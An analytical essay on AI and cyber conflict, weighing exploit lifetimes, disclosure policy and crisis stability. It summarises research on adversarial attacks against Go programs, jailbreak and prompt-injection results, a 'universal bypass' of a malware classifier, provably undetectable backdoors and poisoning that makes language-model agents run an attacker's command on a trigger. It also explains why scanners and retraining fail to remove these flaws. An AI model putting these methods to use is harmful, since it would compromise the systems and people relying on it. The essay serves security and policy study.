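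Holding spare exploits protects an agency well against rediscovery but hardly at all against theft, which can expose the whole collection at once. Suppose an agency has ten exploits, each with an 87% chance of going a year without being rediscovered. It should expect to lose one or two a year, and if the losses are independent, it will almost never lose all ten this way. If there is also a 5% yearly chance that someone steals and publishes the whole collection, each exploit's chance of staying secret for the year falls only slightly, to 83%, but the agency now has a 5% chance each year of losing everything.

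Rediscoveries are not fully independent. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that when one flaw becomes public, others rush to search the same part of the code. Developers also reuse components, so when someone else's exploit leaks, they have to check whether it shares any components with their own.

If A learned that a thief had copied its exploit against B, A would have a strong reason to use the exploit quickly, because the details might appear online within a day. A would also have a reason to hesitate, because the thief might already have sold the details to B. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed did not believe that leaks had made any of their exploits unusable, but they seldom learn what customers do with an exploit after buying it.

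### AI bug-finding in 2026

Both studies cover a period when people found flaws by reading code or running "fuzzers", programs that feed software junk data until it crashes. By 2026 AI models could do much of this work. When the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, it showed that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers also used the model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

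On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Their letter described "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

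These announcements establish that AI can find flaws, but even a large number of discoveries will shorten the life of old exploits only if they include the flaws that states are holding. There is good reason to expect that they will. Ablon and Bogart attribute the small overlap in their data partly to differences in technique, since fuzzers and patient human readers find different flaws. A model that can read code as a skilled person does removes some of that difference. Herr and colleagues argue that widely available tools such as fuzzers make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. If most searchers come to rely on the same few models, their discoveries should coincide more often.

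A state with access to an unreleased AI model, however, may find flaws that no one else can, and these would stay secret until rivals had a comparable model. Slow patching will also keep some exploits working even if AI finds the flaws quickly. Ablon and Bogart note that nearly a million machines still had the Conficker worm six years after the flaw it used was patched.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on December 5, disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both groups made their discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed.

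The statement leaves open whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates. If the weaknesses are the same, two teams found flaws that the world's cryptographers had missed, at nearly the same time, once both had capable enough models. A state that had known about those flaws for years would have lost its secret with little warning. If the weaknesses are different, the case instead suggests that such weaknesses are more common than people thought, and a state that lost one might find another. The case is therefore good evidence that rivals can reach similar capabilities at almost the same time, but it does not provide a rediscovery rate.

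The companies' silence about which algorithms are affected also makes sense given the earlier research. Experienced exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that a hint that a particular piece of code has a flaw can be enough for them to find it.

### A rush to attack or an empty stockpile

Faster discovery might make states use their exploits sooner, or make exploits too short-lived to be worth keeping. Both happen in the die example. Suppose AI multiplies the death rate of exploits by an invented factor of ten. Their mean life would fall from 6.9 years to about eight months, and their persistence from 0.87 to 0.23.

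If the leader loses nothing by using the exploit, the lowest roll on which the leader should act falls from 3 to 1, so the leader uses it at the first opportunity. The value of owning the exploit falls from 6.2 to 3.9. Most of the remaining value comes from acting at once, which is worth 3.5 on an average roll. The benefit of storing the exploit for a better occasion nearly disappears.

If the harm from retaliation is set at 3, however, the leader should act on a 4 or higher both before and after discovery becomes ten times faster. The faster discovery only halves the exploit's value, from 2.4 to 1.2. This suggests that AI bug-finding should lead to more spying and petty sabotage, where retaliation is rare, well before it tempts anyone to start a war.

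AI can also replace lost exploits, which the model doesn't account for. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and AI would presumably shorten this. Easy replacement is another reason to use exploits freely for spying, since losing one matters little. But for an attack that A would carry out only once, easy replacement is a reason to wait. In the last week of the four-week die example, an 80% chance of finding a new exploit that lasts one more week would make waiting worth 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8, so A should no longer act on a 1 or a 2.

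Whether A can count on replacing a lost exploit depends on how many flaws there are, and specialists disagreed about this long before AI could look for them. Ablon and Bogart cite the security specialists Bruce Schneier, who considered flaws plentiful, and Dan Geer, who thought them scarce enough for the US government to buy up the market. If flaws are plentiful, AI gives both sides a steady supply of new exploits, and no single one is worth a war. If they are scarce, defenders with good AI could eventually remove most of the flaws in a system. A would then be losing its last exploits with no prospect of new ones, and the pressure to use them would be strongest while the flaws were being removed.

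That period may be uneven and dangerous. The August letter urged defenders to use the limited time before attackers grew stronger, but an attacker with a stock of old exploits also has limited time to use them, since they stop working as defenders scan and repair their systems. If A knows that B is about to scan all its code with a new model, A faces a deadline much like the one set by a scheduled update, except that it applies to every exploit A holds against B's software.

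### Disclosing flaws or keeping them

A government that finds a flaw can keep it for its own use or tell the software's maker, who can then repair it. In the United States, agencies make this choice together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, more than 91% of flaws have been disclosed since 2014. Every flaw counts equally in that figure, but the few that a government keeps are likely to be the ones it values most.

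A higher rediscovery rate strengthens the case for disclosure. At a persistence of 0.94, someone else has a 17% chance of finding a flaw within three years. At 0.87 the chance is 34%, and at 0.23 it is nearly 99%. At that last level, the government would be leaving its own citizens exposed in exchange for an exploit it could keep for only a few months. Herr told CyberScoop in 2017 that if rediscovery was as common as his data suggested, the number of flaws kept for operations "should be lower or subject to more aggressive scrutiny".

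Disclosure can also calm a rivalry, because a state that gives up an exploit no longer has to worry about losing it. This works best for software that both sides use. If A found a flaw in an open-source library used in both its own AI systems and B's, reporting it would protect A and remove a temptation to strike first. But the exploit that matters most in the standoff over the strait might be in software that only B's missile crews use. None of A's citizens depend on that software, so a process that weighs intelligence value against public safety would give A no reason to report the flaw. A's only reason to disclose it to B would be crisis stability, and most governments seem unlikely to do that in the middle of a dispute.

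Disclosure rules can themselves create an incentive to strike first. In 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published a list of questions for officials to consider, which Ablon and Bogart reproduce. Most concern the harm a flaw could do and the chance that others will find it. One is whether the government could use the flaw for a short time before disclosing it. An agency that gets permission on those terms has a fixed period in which to act and nothing to gain by saving the exploit. A rule requiring disclosure after, say, six months would have the same effect. Prompt disclosure avoids this problem, as does a review with no fixed date.

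Anthropic and OpenAI first reported the cryptographic weaknesses their models had found to the US government, and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. On December 2, three federal bodies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that a separate notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". Before the December 2 announcement, American officials knew of weaknesses that other governments may not have known about.

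A weakness in the mathematics cannot be patched quickly, as an ordinary bug can, so users must move to different algorithms. Both companies plan to finish moving in the first half of 2027. The warning gives defenders time to do this, but any state that has independently found such a weakness can also use the warning to estimate how long it has left to exploit it against those who follow the advice.

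## Go-playing AIs and whether a known weakness can be removed

A patch usually stops a software exploit, but a flaw that a model picked up in training may be harder to remove. Some of the best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a way to beat it almost every time. Over the next year and a half, KataGo's developer and other researchers tried to remove the weakness.

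### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues gave themselves "gray-box" access, meaning they could run KataGo's neural network on any position and see its output, but could not look at the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run their own copy of a program has at least this much access to it.

They then trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves. The adversary instead played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing at random and would have lost every game against the full-strength program, so Wang and colleagues started it on early versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

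A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points. Its training used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then hand-coded a rule to keep KataGo from passing too early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games.

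When they repeated the training against the patched program, however, they found a second weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often drops only one move before it loses the ring.

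KataGo plays better the more it searches before each move, which is measured in "visits". At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but an adversary using the ring trap beat it in 97.3% of games. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

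The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player, and ranked among the novices after more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server. A person can see that the ring is in danger and capture the stones inside it first, but KataGo does not. By analogy, A might defeat B's targeting system with a much less capable AI, provided it could practise against that system beforehand.

People can also learn the trap. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on the server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat almost anyone.

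### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring trap was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which KataGo was beating in 94.1% of games by May 2023 without looking ahead, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after further training against the new network, the adversary used a slightly different version of the trap to win 47% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

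In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was the developer's own method, which by then had run for more than a year with a larger share of such positions. The second trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, so that the defender would meet many versions of the trap. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the network's design. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

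| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's computing, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, to December 2023 | Ring trap | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Prepared positions, to December 2023 | Ring trap | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Prepared positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Prepared positions, to May 2024 | Ring trap | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
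| Prepared positions, to May 2024 | Ring trap | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring trap, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring trap, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring trap, from a newcomer | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring trap | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift trick, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot capture one in return because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Nearly all the other reliable attacks were variants of the ring trap. A person could defend against these variants about equally easily, but what KataGo learned from one did not carry over well to the others.

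The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against. The attacker in the table that was trained without access to the earlier rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The 467% in the table is high because the vision transformer had received so little training that almost any attack would have used a lot of compute by comparison, so it does not mean that the vision transformer was especially hard to attack.

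Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, but that none of their defences stopped new attacks. They think a defender might eventually succeed by training against a large enough collection of attacks. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as the defence did in the nine-round experiment. Changing the network did not help, so they suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only itself may rarely explore positions of this kind.

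### One attack or a whole class

These results suggest that a class of weakness in a trained AI may survive many rounds of training, even though a particular attack that exploits it may stop working after the next round. The original ring-trap adversary was nearly useless within six months of the developer's first countermeasure, but ring traps as a class still worked in May 2024.

Retraining can also break an attack by accident. Wang and colleagues compared versions of KataGo from before anyone knew about the ring trap, and found that an attack trained on an early version did poorly against later ones.

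As with software exploits, losing one attack matters less if A can find a replacement. To extend Axelrod and Iliev's die example, suppose that A can attack only once, *w* is 0.9, and B retrains so often that A's current attack has only a 20% chance of working next period. If A cannot replace it, A should act on any roll. If A has a 90% chance of replacing a lost attack in time, its chance of having a working one next period is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, and it should wait for a 4 or higher. If attacking takes 3 off A's payoff, the same chance of replacement raises the threshold from a 4 to a 5.

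Tseng and colleagues' figures show that a replacement attack can take much less computation than the original. The original ring-trap adversary took about 2,220 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Adapting it to the May 2023 network took about 1,150 more. Further training from that adapted version took about 1,100 GPU-days to beat the December 2023 network and only about 290, or three days on a hundred processors, to beat the May 2024 one. Three cases with different training schedules do not establish a trend, but there is no sign here that each repair made the next attack take more computation.

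However, the replacements were less reliable. In the earlier example of A's choice between war and peace, attacking made sense only if the exploit had at least a 91% chance of working, or about 45% if A's leaders expected B to attack later anyway. The original ring trap won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, which would have been enough in either case. Its successors won 47%, 65% and 75% at the same setting, which would be enough only if A's leaders already expected war. An approaching update could therefore still put pressure on A to attack before it arrived, even if A was sure of finding another flaw.

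A's incentive to attack before an update also depends on how much time it has to find a new variant. If B installs its update on Friday and the standoff will be over within a week, A may be unable to obtain the new version, find a variant and test it in time. Over several years, A can expect to find new variants and has little reason to attack just because one is about to stop working. A would have a stronger reason to attack before a change that removed the whole class of weaknesses at once, such as B replacing the AI with human analysts. A's leaders might also expect a new model design to do this, although the vision transformer experiment suggests that they could be wrong.

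A lasting weakness looks worse to B, which may know about it and be unable to fix it. Musser and colleagues expect organisations will often keep these vulnerable systems running and try to limit the damage. B would then have a reason to worry in every crisis, but no deadline for acting.

### Weaknesses that several systems share

An attack "transfers" if it works on a system other than the one it was built for. Wang and colleagues tried their adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, on two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low because the adversary chose its moves as if its opponents would play like KataGo, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs. Pelrine, who could adapt to his opponent, beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Others have used ring traps against more programs, including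 FineArt, whose code is not public.

This gives A a way to attack a system it has never seen. A could look for a weakness in an openly available model that resembles B's and hope that B's system shares it. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes attacks that researchers found on small, freely available language models and that then worked on the most advanced ones. The Go results suggest that A should not expect much from an attack it transfers without changes. A 6% win rate would not justify a war under either of the thresholds above, so A would need to understand the weakness well enough to adapt the attack.

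A shared weakness is also easier for others to find. Any state can study the same open model, and an attack that one expert can learn from game records is easy to pass on. Knowledge of the weakness could therefore spread faster than an exploit for software that only B uses. That might push A to act sooner, since a third country could use the weakness first and alert B. But if an outsider publishes one version of the attack, B may block only that version.

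A's own AI might have the weakness too. The Go programs share it even though different teams wrote them, probably because the teams trained them in similar ways. Two armed forces that train targeting systems on similar images, with similar methods, could end up with similar blind spots. If A used the weakness against B, it would show B how to attack A. That risk could make A more cautious if A's leaders knew their own AI was vulnerable.

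Disclosure would also work differently than it does for shared software, where everyone can install the patch after a state reports a flaw. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo's developer records of their games, and the developer trained the program to beat the original adversary. But people also learned the trap from the published work, and variants of it kept working. If no one knows how to remove a weakness, disclosing it may help attackers on both sides more than it helps defenders.

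### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer evidence concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to help with something its maker has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. Prompt injection is closer to A's problem, because B might use a language model to summarise intercepted documents, some of which A could have written.

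Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against these attacks. The original papers for most of the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team tailored its attacks to each defence and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. It allowed itself a great deal of computing power because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another team that tested eight prompt-injection defences and got past all of them.

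The pattern is older than language models. Nasr and colleagues recall that researchers have regularly broken published defences for image recognition, and those against backdoors and poisoned data. *Position* (2025) attributes this to people building each defence against a specific attack, so it usually offers little protection against other kinds. The KataGo developer's prepared positions had the same limitation.

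The large AI companies have nevertheless made their models much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested by late 2025. But for some kinds of request, the institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, and attributes the increase to engineering work. More capable models were barely more resistant than others, which fits the experience with KataGo.

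Progress since then has been uneven. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. In July, FAR.AI, a research group that employs several of the Go researchers, measured what it would cost to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Adam Gleave, who worked on both Go studies, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about defences but has become less so, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

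These results complicate the idea that A can always find another flaw. If B invests heavily in defence, the next attack may exist but take 40 times as much effort to find, and A might see its opportunity shrinking over months. That would give A a familiar preventive motive, with no fixed date. However, most of the figures are for safeguards against misuse by a chatbot's own users, so they can't be read as success rates against a system that classifies ships.

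They also measure how hard a model is to break, not how long a successful attack keeps working. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks modelled on the one for software flaws. A common scale could eventually let researchers collect lifetime data like Ablon and Bogart's.

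B may be able to make a weakness less useful to A without removing it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against prompt injection, argues that an attacker can always adapt to a better detector of malicious text. The defences that did best in its tests instead restricted which sources a system could use for the details of an action. Similarly, B could fire only at ships that a separate radar crew had confirmed. A might still fool the AI, but would gain less from doing so.

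### From a board game to a secret military system

Wang and colleagues could practise against KataGo as often as they liked. The program was free, its entire training history was public, and it did not change while they attacked it. Every game ended with a clear result, and losing had no consequences for them. A has none of these advantages against B's targeting system. It might steal a copy of the model, but it would not know whether B had since replaced it, and it could not see whether an attack had made a ship disappear from B's screens. Unless A had planted the flaw itself, it would have to rely on guesswork and tests against imitations of the system.

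An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that in a public contest in November 2026, the success rate per attempt to break a model ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 tries for an even chance against the first model and about 6 against the second. Contestants could keep trying, so they broke even the most resistant model. A might get only one try before B noticed, and a 0.3% chance of success is too low to base a military plan on.

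In other ways, a Go-playing AI should be easier to defend than a military system, which is partly why Tseng and colleagues chose Go. KataGo is far better than any human, its opponents can make only a limited set of legal moves, and it learned by playing against an opponent who was trying to win. B's system has to interpret a messy physical world through sensors that A can try to deceive. A's leaders can therefore reasonably believe that B's AI has weaknesses, but it is much harder for them to know that they have found one that will work when they attack.

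B's engineers have the access that A lacks. They can train attackers against their own model before A does, and do so again after every update. But because the system is secret, few other people are looking for weaknesses. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited either of KataGo's weaknesses in the three years before their study, although professionals and enthusiasts used the program throughout that time. B could test its system in good faith for years and still miss a similar weakness.

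## AI cyber defences and the incentive to break in early

A has no copy of B's secret AI to practise on, but it might steal one by breaking into the network where B builds it, ideally years before any crisis. Hoffman's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021) argues that this temptation could destabilise rivalries once states use AI to guard their computer networks. If such an AI protects B's targeting computers, A must get past it before A's exploit can blind those computers.

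Some defensive AI systems sort files into malicious and harmless. Others learn a network's normal activity and raise an alarm when something unusual happens. Hoffman was most interested in a kind that existed mainly in academic research in 2021. It would learn by trial and error to isolate infected machines and lure intruders toward decoys, without waiting for a human.

### Why an attacker would break in early

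In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber used publicly accessible information to work out how Cylance's machine-learning antivirus product judged files. They noticed that its model strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. When they added these sequences to 384 malicious files, the model classified 84% of them as benign. Skylight called this a "universal bypass". Cylance disputed the description and announced a fix soon afterwards. The episode shows how much an attacker gains from knowing how a model works, though it is not evidence of how well antivirus software performs today.

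Skylight could take its time studying a commercial product, but A cannot buy B's defences. An attack that A developed against a substitute model might not work on B's system, and Hoffman points out that probing the real system might alert B. The surest method is to steal the training data or the trained model. With a complete copy of the model, A can adjust its malware until the copy no longer detects it.

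A could also tamper with the model while B is still developing it. Hoffman cites an experiment in which researchers altered 1% of a malware classifier's training data. The classifier then let through 97% of malicious files that carried a mark the researchers had chosen. Developers often adapt models that others have trained, and a backdoor in the original can carry over into the adapted version. A might therefore find it easier to break into a contractor than into B's military network, and one break-in could give it a way into several systems.

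Theft and tampering both take time, so an attack that A launches during a standoff may depend on a break-in two years earlier, when relations were good.

### Why a defender would break in too

B cannot simply patch its model, because retraining it against one deception may leave it open to others, as the Go experiments also showed. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Hoffman's paper, says in a related report that training a model to resist deception also often makes it less accurate, because the model has to ignore some of the patterns that help it recognise malware.

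Repeated attempts help attackers here too. Hoffman cites Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike, who calculated that if a detector catches 99% of attempts, an attacker who tries 500 times is over 99% likely to get past it.

B can't prepare for every attack, so it would like to know which ones A has ready. B could break into A's networks, copy A's tools and retrain its own model against them. It might not need to retrain if A's malware relies on an ordinary software flaw, because it could patch the flaw or send a signature that identifies the malware to all its systems at once.

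Both states therefore have a reason to break in even if neither intends to attack. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which a step one state takes to protect itself makes its rival less safe. B may enter A's networks only to look at A's tools, but the same access would let B do damage, and A cannot see B's intentions.

### What this could do to a crisis

Hoffman expects a crisis to have three effects, one of which is a rush for information. A state that has not studied its rival's defences will try to do so in the first days, because it needs time to build an attack or retrain a model. Intrusions would then increase just when both sides are most alert for them.

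A state may also be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack. Suppose B discovers an intruder in the network where it trains its defensive model. The intruder may have copied some files, found a fatal flaw in the model or planted a backdoor, and the traces could look much the same. Acton makes a similar argument about malware in nuclear command systems. Hoffman adds that B may have no quick way to check whether its AI still works against this particular intruder, so it can't rule out the worst case. The break-in may also be months old and have nothing to do with the crisis.

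Hoffman's remaining concern is that attacks tailored to a model will stop working sooner if the model keeps retraining, which would add to the pressure on A to use them. B might also consider striking first if it found a critical flaw in its own AI that it could not fix.

### Why a backdoor differs from a discovered flaw

A backdoor in a model may be usable only by whoever planted it, unlike an accidental flaw, which anyone may find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such backdoors are possible in principle, even when a defender looks for them.

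In one hypothetical case, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers a model that passes all the bank's tests, but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

The first method uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the model, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally. To trigger the backdoor, the company signs the message part and writes the signature into the other part. The checker verifies the signature and overrides the model's decision.

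This method works with any classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input for which the altered model and the original give different outputs. Watching the company use the backdoor does not help anyone else use it on a new application. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker, so an engineer who inspected the model's internals might notice it.

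Their second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the whole model and all its training data. It applies to certain simple networks in which the trainer picks the numbers in the first layer at random. A dishonest trainer picks numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. In the main version of the proof, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. But others can use this backdoor more easily than the first, because anyone who sees one triggered input can learn to trigger it on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a model trained by normal methods could be both perfectly hidden and impossible to copy.

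They also proved that a trainer can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of training. A signature backdoor could therefore survive updates, though not if B trained a new model from scratch. B's engineers might also become suspicious of a model that never changed when they retrained it.

### Poisoning experiments

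The company in these proofs controls the whole training process, but A might control only some of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poisoned data an attacker would need. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

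The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning a larger model may therefore take no more documents than poisoning a smaller one, and a larger training set gives an attacker more places to hide them.

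But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product. They separately planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor, and how much it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

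Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, partly answered the question about later training. They trained three models on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer. When the trigger was text that would naturally occur in the victim's own work, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was an unusual string the attacker had to insert. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

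The smallest agent's rate was only 13.1% with the natural trigger, so larger models may be more vulnerable, but Hu and colleagues tested no model close to the size of a leading one. They also used about half a million poisoned documents, far more than the earlier study. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the inserted trigger, the largest agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. A might also get one attempt instead of 32.

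Neither study involved a military system. B's classified radar data is not on the public web, so A would need a spy or a careless contractor to poison it. A would probably find it easier to target a public language model that B later adapts.

### Scanning for backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) described a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner prompts a model to output memorised text, then looks for fragments that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it requires the model's files, which B would have.

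Later work suggests that B should not rely on such a scan. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined the idea that a backdoored model will leak the data used to poison it. Out of 512 random outputs from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, only one was related to the backdoor. That test covered a single backdoor, but Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen* and found no method that reliably exposed all of them. One search ranked the true trigger first among some 24,000 candidate words in 14 of 28 configurations, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. Three methods that had to construct the trigger never found it.

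Finding a backdoor is also easier than removing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified many features inside two kinds of model that reliably responded to a trigger, but switching most of these off rarely stopped the backdoor from working. Microsoft's scanner can't repair a model either, and the main option is to discard it, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. If B discarded its defensive AI in the middle of a standoff, it would remove a defence that A would otherwise have to overcome.

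Whoever plants a backdoor has less control over it in these experiments than in the proofs. Microsoft found that incomplete or garbled triggers often work, and in some models a single fragment is enough. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it. A third country, or B's own engineers, could discover a backdoor like that by accident.

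### Why a durable backdoor allows A to wait

Axelrod and Iliev's die example shows how much durability affects timing. Suppose A has an attack tailored to the current version of B's defence and a backdoor. If unused, the tailored attack has a 20% chance of still working next period, and the backdoor has a 95% chance. If A uses either, that chance falls to 10%. These numbers are invented, and *w* is 0.9 as before. A should use the tailored attack on any roll, but save the backdoor for a 4 or higher. If retaliation would reduce A's gain by 3, A should use the tailored attack on a 4 or higher and the backdoor on a 5 or higher.

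Hoffman's worry about expiring exploits therefore applies mainly to tailored attacks. A state that has planted a backdoor in B's models can usually wait to use it. It may attack sooner if it learns that B is about to scan or replace the models, since the backdoor's chance of survival could then fall from 95% to 20% in a day. Better scanners would protect B in the long run, but announcing the date of the first scan would be unwise because it could prompt an attack before then.

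### Have cyber operations led to war?

Hoffman calls the argument a possible worst case and does not estimate how likely it is. The historical record is reassuring, as Schneider also found in a review of cyber operations. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, say that no state had answered another state's cyberattack with military force. States have sometimes used cyber operations instead of force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed an attack on Iranian computer systems, and Iran did not respond violently.

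Healey and Jervis accept this evidence but doubt that it applies to a severe crisis, because almost all of it comes from the relative peace between major powers after 1991. Leaders who expect to avoid war like cyber operations because these are usually reversible and kill nobody, but the same qualities make a cyberattack a tempting opening move for leaders who think war is coming anyway. Healey and Jervis quote a warning from a report co-authored by Jim Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, that a state may strike early because it fears its rival will soon become less vulnerable. A's leaders would be in that position just before B's update.

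Like Schneider, they draw a parallel with Pearl Harbor, but focus on the weapons. Japan had torpedoes that worked in shallow harbours, and a state with a secret weapon like that has a reason to use it before the enemy finds a counter. However, they have no example of a state going to war to avoid wasting a cyber exploit. They also cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who asks what the attacker would do after the first blow, since the victim could restore its systems and fight back. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, call this continuing debate one of the most important in the field.

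Hoffman also mentions that defensive AI could calm a crisis, because if A needs months to prepare an attack on an unfamiliar model, it can't retaliate on impulse. This protection is probably weaker now that AI can do much of the work of finding flaws and writing exploits.

### Hoffman's assumptions in 2026

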